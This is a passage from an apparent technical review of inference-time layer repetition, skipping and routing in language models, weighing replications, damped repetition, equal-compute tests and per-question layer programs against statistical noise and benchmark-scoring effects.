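### Replications on other models

The most striking replication claim concerns Mistral's Devstral-24B model. In *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, xlayn (2026) ran layers 12 to 14 twice and tested the modified model on 50 questions per benchmark. Correct answers rose from 11 to 38 on logical deduction, from 24 to 32 on GSM8K, and from 36 to 39 on short programming tasks.

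The rise in logical deduction is far too large to be sampling noise. But each question has five options, so the original model's 22% was about what guessing would get, which is odd for a model that solved nearly half the school maths problems and most of the programming tasks. The scoring program may have rejected the format of its answers, in which case repeating the layers could have changed the format more than the reasoning. The strict GSM8K score also depends on answer format. The gain of three programming tasks could easily be chance.

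xlayn first chose settings with Ng's two probes, but this did not produce a better model. The model improved only after xlayn added a third probe, for reasoning. This probe was later described as a small subset of the benchmark tasks themselves, so the final test was not fully independent of the search. Ng had hoped that any setting good at arithmetic and emotion would be good in general, but this result did not bear that out. In a later rerun, GSM8K scores again improved a great deal, while scores in other categories fell slightly. Running the block four times lowered the scores.

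Commenters disagreed about why repetition would help. One, 4bpp, suggested that later training had damaged the model's reasoning and that repeating certain layers disrupts the mechanism responsible. 4bpp proposed testing this by skipping the block instead of repeating it. Skipping should lower the score if the block refines the answer, but might raise it if the block contains something harmful.

The results for single layers were different in a smaller model. Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%* describes a scan of all 667 settings of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, using Ng's 16 arithmetic questions and 16 emotion scenarios. Running layer 21 twice raised the combined score from 1.054 to 1.179, an increase of 11.9%. Running layers 14 to 35 twice gave the highest score, 1.202, but added 22 layers.

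The author was surprised that 14 of the 35 single-layer repeats beat the original, and concluded that layers are less specialised in small models than in large ones. If repeating a layer changed the score at random, about half of the repeats would beat the original, so 14 out of 35 doesn't suggest a general benefit. The contrast with larger models also depends on Ng's first finding that repeating a single layer almost never helps, which his larger tests on Qwen3.5-27B undermined. Austin's Nerdy Things lists the benefit of repeating layer 33 in that model as 1.5%, but this appears to be the amount of extra computation.

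The highest-scoring setting also conflicts with the post's account of the model. The author divides Qwen3-4B into encoding, reasoning and decoding layers, as Ng did, and warns that repeating layers from 30 onwards produces garbage. Yet the highest-scoring setting repeats every layer from 14 to the end. Either the last layers can be repeated safely when the whole second half runs again, or the top score is partly luck. The author did not test the highest-scoring settings on new questions and recommends doing so before relying on them.

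### CircuitProbe and model size

A full sweep takes hours or days. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) proposes predicting the best block from a few measurements on 10 to 50 short texts, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The method records how far each layer moves the residual stream, $\|h_i - h_{i-1}\|$, where $h_i$ is the stream after layer $i$. Early in a model, this distance can differ by a factor of 10 to 50 between neighbouring layers. One score is higher for blocks where the distance has stabilised, and another is higher for blocks whose changes are unusually large and vary most between inputs. The method puts both scores on the same scale and uses the higher one as the block's final score.

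In all nine models tested, the first score picked a block in roughly the first quarter of the layers, and the second picked one at or next to the end. The scores seem built to produce this result. Lad and colleagues observed that transformers generally stabilize after the first few layers and make their largest updates near the end, so the procedure would probably pick an early and a late block in almost any model. Panuganti, however, calls the blocks two kinds of "reasoning circuit" and treats their presence in every model as a discovery. Neither block is in the middle, where Ng found his best blocks.

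Only repeating the layers can show whether the predicted blocks help. Panuganti reports detailed results for three models, from sweeps of 10, 12 and 42 settings. In Mistral 7B, running three early layers twice raised the score on a reasoning probe from 29.4% to 70.6%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, moving from the best block to one a few layers later lowered the reasoning score from 100% to 94.1%, which Panuganti cites as evidence of precise boundaries. All these percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, so the probe apparently had 17 questions and the drop in Qwen was a single wrong answer.

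The paper is also inconsistent about its prediction for Qwen 2.5 7B. It describes the best block, layers 3 to 5, as the method's top early choice, but its list of predictions gives layers 6 to 10.

Panuganti then tested six models on 250 questions, 100 from GSM8K and 150 from three BBH tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Original | Block repeated | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
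| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral | 7.2B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.6B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Panuganti concludes from these results that repetition helps models of up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion or more. Several of the differences are too small to support this. If repetition changes 40 answers at random, the number of correct answers will typically rise or fall by about six. By that standard, only the scores of TinyLlama and Mistral clearly changed, and these models belong to different families, so the difference between them need not be due to size. The baseline scores are also strange, because the 1.5B Qwen model beat both larger ones by about ten points. The scoring program looked for the expected answer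 anywhere in the text, so the results may partly reflect how each model writes its answers.

Ng takes the opposite view of model size. In small models he found no block that helped across tasks when repeated, only blocks that improved one ability and worsened another. He thinks that encoding, reasoning and decoding are mixed together in small models and separate as models grow, which would explain his success with a 72-billion-parameter model.

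These results do not yet settle which of them is right. Panuganti tested early and late blocks, but tested no model between 20 and 32 billion parameters, the range that includes Devstral-24B and Qwen3.5-27B. Ng used tiny probes to choose the blocks in his small models. Under Panuganti's rule, repeating blocks should harm Qwen3-8B, but Westerhoff and colleagues saw slight gains from repeating some of its middle blocks. A fair test would repeat blocks at the same relative depths in one family of models, from the smallest to the largest, and use the same large set of questions for all of them.

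### How much of the gain could be luck

If thousands of settings are tested on 16 questions, the best one will look good even if repeating layers does nothing useful. Suppose each setting changes whether the model gets four of the questions right, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. All four changes will be improvements one time in 16. Among 3,240 settings, about 200 would then gain four questions out of 16, or 25 percentage points, by luck.

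Ng's probes give partial credit, which reduces the effect of luck. If the change in score on one question has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 16 questions has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{16} = 0.05$. By luck alone, the highest of 3,240 independent results would on average be about 3.6 standard errors above zero, a gain of 0.18. The results are not independent, because all settings are tested on the same questions and neighbouring settings repeat mostly the same layers. But even if they were equivalent to only 100 independent settings, the best would still gain about 0.13. On Qwen3.5-27B, Ng's best single block gained 0.12 on the arithmetic probe and 0.09 on the emotion probe. Doing well on both by luck is harder, but adding the two scores also adds their noise. By the same calculation, the best combined gain from 100 independent settings would be about 0.18, compared with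 the 0.21 that Ng found.

The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, but layer 33 gained at least 0.08 less on 16 scenarios than on 139, which suggests that errors of this size do occur.

Luck can also produce convincing maps. If repeating layers 45 to 51 happens to suit several of the 16 questions, repeating layers 44 to 51 or 45 to 52 will probably suit some of the same ones. The lucky settings will then form a patch with edges, much like the patches that Ng interprets as circuits. His statistical model ranked 232 settings left out of its training data with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, so the scores do depend on the layers in a regular way. But it predicted scores on the same small probes, so it could have learned which layers suit those particular questions. Much of the correlation may also come from separating settings that badly damage the model from harmless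 ones, which is easy.

The remedy is to test on new questions, and the gains shrank when Ng did so with larger tests. His search covered single blocks and combinations of blocks, and the best combination gained 0.24 on the two small probes together. On the larger tests, the best of all 397 settings gained 0.13, and the four leading settings gained only 0.02 to 0.03 in arithmetic. Some of this drop may have another cause, since the larger arithmetic test had more square roots and a smaller share of cube roots.

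For the emotion score, the same assumed standard deviation gives a standard error of about 0.017 over 139 scenarios, and the best of 397 independent settings would gain about 0.05 by luck. Ng measured gains of 0.09 to 0.10, so repetition probably does raise this model's emotion score, though it might do so by changing how the model uses the rating scale rather than how well it understands people.

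Results from a small test can be misleading. Mistral 7B gained seven correct answers on the 17-question test but lost 14 on the 250-question one. People are also less likely to write separate posts about failures. In a comment on xlayn's thread, kgeist mentioned repeating layers in Qwen models by guesswork and getting garbage.

For Qwen2-72B, the leaderboard scores are the best evidence that the gains are not just a result of selection. Ng did not use the leaderboard's six benchmarks when searching the 3,241 settings, so a lucky pick cannot have inflated those scores. They are still subject to ordinary sampling error, and Ng gives no margins of error. The largest gain in points was on MuSR, where it amounts to fewer than thirty of the 756 questions.

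The leaderboard results also cannot show that repeating layers 45 to 51 works better than repeating other middle layers. They compare only one repeated block with no repetition, and arithmetic scores improved across a broad region of Ng's map, which suggests that many other middle blocks might have done as well. Submitting a few random seven-layer blocks from the same region would have shown whether the search had found a particular circuit or the model simply benefits from a little more depth.

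## Repeating a block in smaller steps, and at equal cost

Ng repeated his blocks at full strength, so the layers after them received each block's change roughly twice. Chen and colleagues regard this doubling as the main fault of naive repetition and developed damped repetition to avoid it.

### One full step or several short ones

Write $g(x)$ for the block's output and $G(x) = g(x) - x$ for its change to the stream. Chen and colleagues treat one pass through the block as an approximate solution of the differential equation

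$$\frac{dx}{dt} = G(x)$$

The equation gives the direction and speed at which $x$ moves from any position. Euler's method follows the resulting path approximately. It works out the speed at the current position, moves in a straight line for a short time $h$, and then works out the speed again. One such step is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + h\,G(x)$$

With $h = 1$ this is just $g(x)$, so a normal pass is one Euler step from time 0 to time 1. Naive repetition takes a second full step and ends near time 2, but the later layers learned to process the stream as it is at time 1. Damped repetition covers the same unit of time in $K$ shorter steps:

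$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \tfrac{1}{K}G(x_k) = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)x_k + \tfrac{1}{K}\,g(x_k)$$

The three-coordinate example shows the difference when the pair that runs the reader first starts from (1, 0, 0) with $K = 2$. In the first half-step, coordinate 2 is 0, so the reader adds nothing, and the writer adds 0.25 instead of 0.5. In the second, coordinate 2 is 0.25, so the reader adds 0.05, half of the 0.1 it would normally add, and the writer adds its other 0.25.

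| How the reader-first pair runs | Result |
|---|---|
| One normal pass | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| Two full passes | (1, 1.0, 0.2) |
| Two half-steps | (1, 0.5, 0.05) |
| Very many tiny steps | (1, 0.5, 0.1) |

Coordinate 2 no longer overshoots, and the reader has made a weak version of the link that the wrong order prevented. For a general block, the first-order expansion gives

$$x + G + \frac{K-1}{2K}\,J_GG$$

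after $K$ damped steps, compared with $x + 2G + J_GG$ after two full passes. Damping removes the doubled change and keeps part of the correction $J_GG$, the block's response to its own output. With two steps, it keeps a quarter. One version of Chen and colleagues' recipe then averages the damped result with the block's normal output, which leaves an eighth. Damped repetition is therefore a much smaller intervention than naive repetition, and a model can tolerate it for that reason alone.

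### Does a trained block follow such a path?

Any function can be written as its input plus a change, so calling a block an Euler step is just notation. The substantive claim is that following the path more accurately gives a better result. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because the later layers adapted to the output of one full step, including its error. When the toy pair runs in its normal order, one pass puts 0.2 in coordinate 3, two half-steps put 0.25 there, and very many tiny steps put 0.3. If later layers learned to use 0.2, the more accurate values are slightly worse inputs for them.

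Chen and colleagues' own tests count against the claim. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they tried three standard methods that follow a smooth path more closely than Euler's: the midpoint method, Heun's method and fourth-order Runge–Kutta. Averaged over 16 tasks, all three scored below the unmodified model and 0.65 to 0.92 points below damped repetition. Chen and colleagues concede that the block does not behave like a smooth differential equation.

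Results from their tiny trained network support the same conclusion. Damped repetition did far less damage there than naive repetition, but it still raised the error from 0.015 to 0.36 with two steps and to 1.04 with eight. The error grew even though smaller steps should have brought the stream closer to the endpoint. The equation gives a good reason to avoid doubling a block's change, but it doesn't explain why a damped repeat should improve an answer.

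### Block length and position

Chen and colleagues ran blocks of different lengths in the middle of the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with two damped steps each.

| Layers in the block | Change in 16-task average (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 (all) | −27.73 |

Blocks of four layers worked best in this model and in two of the three others they compared. They interpret the drop at six layers as a limit on how much of the model can safely run again. A longer block makes a larger change, so even half of that change is a large step to take before recomputing. But the differences among short blocks are small, and repeating twelve layers did slightly less harm than repeating six, so the table is better evidence that short blocks are safer than it is for any exact length.

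The best position was usually near the middle, at 45–60% of the model's depth, but many others also worked. In Qwen3-4B-Base, repeating 13 of the 16 four-layer blocks tested raised the average, and these ranged from about a fifth to more than four-fifths of the way through the model. In the 1.7B model, only 9 of 17 did, about what chance would give. Ng's circuits should have sharper boundaries than this, but damping may blur them, since it shrinks both the benefit and the harm of every repeat.

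Finely adjusting which layers to repeat was also risky. Repeating layers 7 to 10 of the 1.7B model raised its average on the 16 tasks by 0.92 points but lowered its score on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, by 1.38. Repeating a block in the 0.6B model raised the average by 1.33 points and lowered the MMLU score by 1.21. Chen and colleagues excluded both results from their main results and acknowledge that the 16-task average is too noisy to support claims about differences of less than a point.

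### The reported gains

For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, damped repetition raised MMLU-Pro from 57.1% to 59.8% and GPQA from 33.7% to 35.7%. Across 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 stayed within 0.3 points and six got worse. The losses were mainly in small models trained to imitate larger ones. Llama 3.2 1B lost 1.36 points on MMLU-Pro even after a search for a better setting.

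According to the main text, these results come from one fixed recipe, not tuned for individual benchmarks. But an appendix describes a search over block position, length, number of steps and other choices for each combination, with about 720 trials, or 16 per result. If repetition changes 10% of the answers at random on GPQA, which has 448 questions, the best of 16 independent settings would typically gain about 2.6 points by luck, more than the reported gain. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so luck would add only about half a point there, and the gain of 2.64 points is probably real.

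However, the model wrote out its reasoning on MMLU-Pro, so it might have improved by finishing more answers or formatting them better. The gain also depended heavily on the vectors that each layer stores for every token during generation, which let later tokens attend to it. The gain was 2.64 points when the repeated layers stored vectors computed from their normal input, but 1.00 when they stored vectors computed from the repeated result. Most of the benefit therefore depended on keeping what later tokens read from those layers close to normal.

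Chen and colleagues also claim that gains are concentrated in difficult science and maths. Their example is a setting on Qwen3-4B-Base that gained at least two points in seven of MMLU's 57 subjects, including 5.9 in college physics. Losses in other subjects outweighed these gains, and the overall average fell by 0.11 points. The rise in college physics is only six questions, and picking out the most improved of 57 small tests will turn up a few large gains by chance.

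A fairer test used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, with layers 22 to 24 chosen before any scoring. Scores rose on eight benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Chen and colleagues ran 19 tasks but list only those where damped repetition or Heun's method helped, so the average effect on this model is unknown.

### When layers choose between experts

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. When a whole block runs again, other layers have changed the stream since each router's last choice, so the router may select different experts. The second pass would then compute a different function from the first, and the steps would no longer follow a single path. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each layer before moving to the next, in the order 13-13-14-14 instead of 13-14-13-14, which they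 say keeps the choice of experts fixed.

In the mixture-of-experts model Moonlight-16B-A3B, repeating a whole block lowered the score on the harder ARC science questions by 1.45 points, while repeating each layer separately raised it by 0.51. But Chen and colleagues overstate the case for separate repetition by calling it necessary, because the gains on Qwen3-30B-A3B came from repeating a whole block, as did the largest gain on any mixture-of-experts model, 2.3 points on ARC in Qwen1.5-MoE. They also infer from accuracy that experts switched, and do not report how often this happened.

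The comparison also bears on Ng's idea that a block works like a recipe, whose steps must run in sequence. If repeating a block helped because its output went back into its first layer, repeating each layer separately should lose most of the benefit. In ordinary models, Chen and colleagues found the two methods about equally good. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, repeating layers 12 to 15 separately scored 0.23 points higher on the 16 tasks than repeating them as a block, but lower on MMLU. Separate repetition does lose most of the benefit in a model trained to loop, for which *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports a gain of 8.7 points from repeating a block and at most 1.7 from repeating its layers separately.

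### Averaging the passes

Averaging the block's outputs is another way to limit the overshoot. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) first tried naive repetition on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They ran every possible block with a loop count of three and tested each version on WinoGrande. Every version did worse than the original model, and some scored close to chance.

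They then replaced the stream after each extra pass with the average of all the block's outputs so far. With one extra pass, the stream is halfway between the block's normal output and its output after a naive repeat. In the reader-first example, the result is (1, 0.75, 0.1), so half the overshoot remains.

Lys and colleagues used WinoGrande to choose one block per model, at roughly 40–60% of the depth, and kept that block for the other benchmarks. Gemma 2 2B's scores rose from 25.0% to 26.0% on GSM8K and from 53.9% to 54.5% on MMLU. These gains are smaller than the margins of error, but across the five benchmarks not used to choose the block, the 2B and 9B Gemma models improved in eight of ten comparisons, with one tie and one decline. If repetition had no effect and the results were independent, at least eight of the nine scores that changed would rise about 2% of the time.

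As a control, Lys and colleagues replaced the effect of the extra passes with random noise of the same size. On the two Gemma models, the noise version scored lower than averaging in 11 of 12 tests and tied in the other. The differences are small, but they suggest that the direction of the block's extra change matters.

Llama 3 8B improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others. Lys and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 does better because it also normalises each part's output before adding it to the stream. But their unmodified Llama scored 34.5% on MMLU, about half of the 66.5% that Elhoushi and colleagues measured for Llama 3 8B. Something probably went wrong in the evaluation, so the comparison between architectures is unreliable.

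### Why Ng's block worked at full strength

Ng's best-known gains came from naive repetition, which both of these groups found harmful. The number of passes may partly explain the difference. Ng ran his block twice, and in a discussion of *LLM Neuroanatomy II* he said that adding the same block several more times had not helped. Lys and colleagues used a loop count of three, and Chen and colleagues' main comparisons used four passes. In Qwen3-0.6B, four naive passes lowered the 16-task average by 10 points. This fits Patrawala and colleagues' finding that the next layer's ability to correct an update began to fail beyond double strength.

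Chen and colleagues' results for exactly two naive passes are unclear. One of their tables lists a gain of 0.51 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, almost as much as for damped repetition. But elsewhere they give the same figure as the gain from damped repetition, and they say naive repetition gets steadily worse with each pass, so the table entry may be a mistake.

The number of passes cannot be the whole explanation. Sukthanker and Cameron found a damped setting for Qwen3-8B that ran layers 13 to 19 twice. When they ran the same layers twice without damping, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 76.3% to 54.0%. Those seven layers are about a fifth of the 8-billion-parameter model, whereas Ng's seven were less than a tenth of the 80 layers of Qwen2-72B. If larger models spread a similar computation over more and smaller steps, as Csordás and colleagues' comparison suggested,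 repeating seven of those steps should disturb the residual stream less.

Ng also picked the best of 3,241 settings, which gained 1.14 points on the leaderboard. Repeating one carefully chosen block can give a small gain even if repeating most blocks does harm. But Lys and colleagues searched every block of Gemma 2 2B and found none that helped when naively repeated, so selection does not explain their result.

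Running Ng's block in two other ways could help explain the gain from repeating it. The first would compute the block's change once and add it at double strength, giving $x + 2G(x)$. If this matched the gain from repetition, the benefit would come from amplifying the block's usual output. The second would be damped repetition, which removes the doubling but keeps some of the block's response to its own output. If only damped repetition kept the gain, that would support Ng's view that the block refines its first result.

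### Two tests for a loop

Even a genuine gain may be a poor use of computation, since repeating $m$ of a model's $N$ layers multiplies the cost of each token by $(N+m)/N$. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore propose two tests that a loop, their term for a repeated block, must pass. The equal-parameter test compares a looped model $L$ with a "twin" $U$, which has the same weights to start with and the same further training but no loop. The equal-compute test compares $L$ with the best result the unlooped model can achieve for no more computation, for example by writing longer answers:

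$$\Delta_{\text{param}} = \mathrm{Acc}(L) - \mathrm{Acc}(U)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{FLOP}} = \mathrm{Acc}(L) - \max_{\mathrm{cost}(e)\,\le\,\mathrm{cost}(L)} \mathrm{Acc}(e)$$

Here $e$ ranges over the unlooped alternatives. A loop pays for itself only if both differences are positive.

The table shows the results of the equal-parameter test. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the loop had no effect. Short fine-tuning used 100 million tokens of worked reasoning, and long fine-tuning used more than 400 million.

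| Model and training | Benchmarks | Unlooped (%) | Looped (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | GSM8K | 89.4 | 91.4 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | MATH-500 | 76.0 | 76.6 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, short | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 44.2 | 48.3 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, short | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, short | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, long | Five benchmarks | 59.7 | 59.7 | 0.98 |
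| Qwen3.5-9B, long | Five benchmarks | 67.6 | 66.3 | 0.16 |

Damped repetition in the frozen Qwen3-8B, at 1.25 times the normal compute, raised its GSM8K score, but the gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That result does not rule out a real effect. A setting that used more compute significantly improved GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, but slowed text generation by a factor of about 1.8. On MATH-500, that setting added less than a point, while taking a majority vote over several answers or switching to the unmodified Qwen3-14B each added four to five.

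Light training removed most of the advantage of looping. One loop raised the frozen Qwen3-8B from 88.7% to 92.0% on GSM8K. After Sukthanker and Cameron trained the looped model and the same model without the loop on the same 33 million tokens, the two scored within a point of each other. A randomly chosen loop that used the same amount of compute then did about as well on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro as the loop they had found by searching.

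Among the models trained with loops, only the 0.8B model passed both tests. It scored 48.0% with the loop, compared with 45.1% for the best unlooped alternative that used no more compute. The benchmarks were hard enough to show improvement in the larger models. On two sets of AIME competition problems and a hard version of GPQA, the 9B model scored 6 to 13 points above the 4B model, while the loop changed the 4B model's scores by less than a point. Sukthanker and Cameron estimate from the difference between the two models that a loop in the 4B model would have to add about 2.5 points to justify its extra compute. They measured an effect of zero, plus or minus 1.1 points. The 9B results are less certain because the long fine-tuning comparison used a single training run.

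They also tried to train the 4B model to benefit from a second pass, by rewarding it when two passes made the right answer more likely than one pass did. Accuracy fell by nine points when they did this after the model had learned to reason, and the loop made almost no difference when they did it before.

With much more training, the looped model did better than its unlooped twin, but not by enough to make up for its extra computation. Sukthanker and Cameron trained the 0.8B model on up to 5.2 billion further tokens of web and maths text. After about half a billion, the looped version predicted new text better than its twin. By 5 billion, the twin would have needed 1.18 times as many tokens to catch up, but the looped model used about 1.25 times as much computation per token. A small looped model that they trained from scratch also did better than its twin but worse than an unlooped model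 trained with the same amount of computation.

### Answers that never finish

Small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they reach the limit on answer length, without giving a final answer. With the loop, the share of answers that the 0.8B model finished rose from 72% to 76% on GSM8K and stayed at 44% on MATH-500. Some of the loop's gain therefore came from finishing more answers, which doesn't require better reasoning.

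A simpler method, budget forcing, does this with almost no extra compute. It stops the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit and makes the model write its answer. This raised the unlooped model from 43.9% to 54.2%, well above the looped model without budget forcing. A fair comparison gives both models budget forcing and lets the unlooped model use any answer length that takes no more compute than the looped model. Under these conditions, the looped model still led by 57.3% to 54.8%. When both models also had three times as much fine-tuning, the looped model led by about four points, and both finished nearly every GSM8K answer.

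Another comparison confirms that the loop did more than help the model finish its answers. On the GSM8K problems that both models finished under ordinary decoding, the looped model got 79.1% right and its twin 75.6%. But the remaining benefit may be narrow, because with budget forcing and the shorter fine-tuning, the loop helped on GSM8K but not on MATH-500. In one training run, reserving 1,024 tokens for the answer instead of 512 also made the gain at the standard length too small to distinguish from chance.

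xlayn's jump in logical deduction and Chen and colleagues' gain on MMLU-Pro, both from repeating layers, would be more convincing with counts of unfinished and unreadable answers before and after the repetition.

### What a repeat can reveal when it does not pay

Whether to use a loop is mainly an engineering question. The looped 0.8B model scored 48%, while the unlooped 4B model scored 83% and took only 1.4 times as long per token. But the 4B model needed about five times the memory, so the loop could still make sense on a phone that has room only for the smaller model.

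Comparing a looped model with a larger one doesn't settle whether a block can usefully process its own output. Even if Qwen3-8B with a repeated block performs worse than Qwen3-14B, the loop could still reveal something about how the layers of Qwen3-8B work together. Finding out requires comparing the loop with other changes to the same model, such as Lys and colleagues' random noise, the same block at double strength, or a different block of equal length.

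Comparisons also need to control for confidence, because a loop can lower perplexity by making an overconfident model less confident. This happened when Sukthanker and Cameron searched for loops in Qwen3-1.7B that lowered perplexity. The best one lowered it by 17%. They then raised the unmodified model's softmax temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the tokens, and its perplexity fell by 27%. With each model at its own best temperature, perplexity was 12% higher with the loop than without it. The loop also reduced MATH-500 accuracy from 68.2% to 59.2%.

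With this correction, Sukthanker and Cameron moved a damped seven-layer loop through 17 positions in Qwen3-8B. Starting the loop in any of the first seven layers broke the model, while starting it between layers 8 and 16 raised average accuracy on three benchmarks. Later positions made no difference or did harm. The corrected perplexity ranked the positions in nearly the same order as the benchmarks did (a rank correlation of 0.90), so the pattern is unlikely to come from chance results on a few questions. Differences in computation cannot explain it either, since every position used the same amount. Evidently, many of the middle layers can take their own output as input when the loop is damped, but the early layers cannot.

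## Choosing a different route through the layers for each question

Ng, Chen and colleagues, and Sukthanker and Cameron all tested altered routes that were the same for every question. A repeat that helps a model answer one question can hurt it on another, so choosing a route for each question might work better than any fixed route. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for the best route for each question in frozen models. The revised conference version (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) added a small network that predicts each question's route without a search.

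### Layer programs

A layer program is the list of layers that a question passes through, in order. If $f_i$ is the whole of layer $i$, including the step that adds its update to the stream, the program $\pi = (i_1, i_2, \dots, i_K)$ computes

$$F_\pi = f_{i_K} \circ \dots \circ f_{i_1}$$

The same program runs for every token of the answer. Li and colleagues call a program valid for a question if the model answers correctly when using it. A valid program may therefore produce the right answer through sound processing or by accident.

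Dividing the layers into segments of one to four neighbours, and skipping, keeping or repeating each segment, limits the number of possible routes. In a seven-layer model, numbered from 0, skipping layer 5 and repeating layers 2 and 3 gives 0-1-2-3-2-3-4-6. A 36-layer model has 138 possible segments, so there are 276 ways to skip or repeat one of them and about 34,000 ways to combine two such edits. Trying them all on every question would take far too long.

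### One step of the search

Li and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The search starts from the standard pass and builds a tree in which each program adds one edit to its parent. It decides which branch to explore by giving each program a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{w}{t} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{t}} - \lambda\,\frac{K}{D}$$

Here $t$ is the number of times the program and its descendants have been tried so far, and $w$ is their total reward, counting 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. $T$ is the total number of trials in the search, $K$ is the program's length and $D$ is the number of layers in the model. The first term favours programs that have worked, the second favours programs with few trials, and the third penalises long programs.

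Both versions of the paper leave out details of the search, so Westerhoff and colleagues wrote their own version of it before the original code came out. They set $c = \sqrt{2}$ and $\lambda = 5$. The following step applies their rules to invented results for a seven-layer model. The search has tried four programs once each, and only one gave the right answer.

| Edit | Answer | Reward term | Exploration term | Length penalty | Score |
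|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip layer 5 | right | 1 | 1.67 | 4.29 | −1.62 |
| Skip layers 3–4 | wrong | 0 | 1.67 | 3.57 | −1.91 |
| Repeat layer 4 | wrong | 0 | 1.67 | 5.71 | −4.05 |
| Repeat layers 2–3 | wrong | 0 | 1.67 | 6.43 | −4.76 |

The program that skips layer 5 has the highest score, so the search selects it and adds a random edit, such as repeating layers 2 and 3. It then runs the model on the question with the new program, 0-1-2-3-2-3-4-6. If the answer is right, the search gives a reward of 1 to both the new program and its parent, which now has two rewards from two trials. Westerhoff and colleagues allow 200 such trials per question.

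With $\lambda = 5$, the length penalty can outweigh correctness. If one of the four programs had skipped three layers and failed, it would have scored −1.19 and beaten the program that gave the right answer. In a 36-layer model, skipping eight layers improves the score by more than a right answer does. The search therefore explores mostly short programs, which makes it more likely to find short valid ones.

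The search needs the right answer to compute each reward, so it cannot answer new questions. Li and colleagues use it only to study which programs exist.

### Programs that give the right answer

The 2026 version tested four models on DART-Math, a set of maths problems at five difficulty levels. The models had only 50 tokens for each answer, which left little room for written reasoning. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved at three of the levels. With edits, a problem counts as solved if any program the search tried gave the right answer.

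| Problems solved (%) | Standard pass | Skips only | Repeats only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 42.3 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 92.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 41.9 | 68.3 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 8.6 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 44.2 |

A shorter program gave the correct answer for 71.9% of the problems that the standard pass solved and for 34.0% of those it got wrong. Harder problems needed repeated layers more often in three of the four models. Li and colleagues conclude that the standard pass often computes more than it needs to and uses only a small part of the model's capacity for reasoning.

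Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the study on six models, including four from the original, and most of these findings held. Combining skips and repeats always beat either alone, and solved 31 to 68 percentage points more problems than the standard pass. In five models, most of the solved problems had a valid program shorter than the standard pass. The need for repeats also rose with difficulty in five models.

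Part of that rise is automatic, however, because a problem that the standard pass solves needs no repeats, and the standard pass solves fewer of the hard problems. In the reproduction, it solved 55% of the problems that Qwen3-8B could solve by any route at the easiest level, but only 24% at the hardest. A larger share of the solvable problems at the hardest level therefore needed some kind of edit, whether or not difficult reasoning benefits from extra depth.

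Li and colleagues report that 57.7% of the segments in valid programs were single layers. In the reproduction, the share was between 21% and 46%, depending on the model. The search method probably explains the difference, because the original code allows edits of several layers only at the first step and builds the rest of a program from single layers. The high share of single layers is therefore poor evidence about the natural size of a model's parts.

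### A router and its reported gains

Li and colleagues trained a router on the valid programs from the search so that it could choose a program without knowing the answer. A separate frozen model turns the question into vectors. A network with about 2.1 million parameters then predicts, for every layer, whether a new segment starts there and whether to skip, keep or repeat it. The software ranks the most probable combinations, and the whole process adds less than 1% to the time of a normal pass.

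At the easiest level, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 54.6% with the router's first choice. Li and colleagues call this a gain of 5.7 points over the unmodified model, which scored 48.9% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. But the unmodified model scored 51.1% when it always took the most probable token, which reduces the gain to 3.5 points, or about five questions in a test set of 141. Other reported gains are much larger. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 17.7% to 46.1% at the same level, and Qwen3-8B from 30.6% to 42.7% at the next.

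The paper also reports that routers trained on maths problems raised scores on other tests, but at least one of these gains may not reflect better maths. LLaMA-3.2-3B's score on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro rose from 19.5% to 40.1% with the router. MindSkip, an earlier method that only skips layers, raised it to 40.4%, even though it cut the same model's accuracy on simple arithmetic word problems from 78.4% to 9.0%. A model that now fails most simple word problems is unlikely to have become better at harder maths, so the unmodified model's low score may have had more to do with the form of its answers than with its ability.

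### Repaired answers

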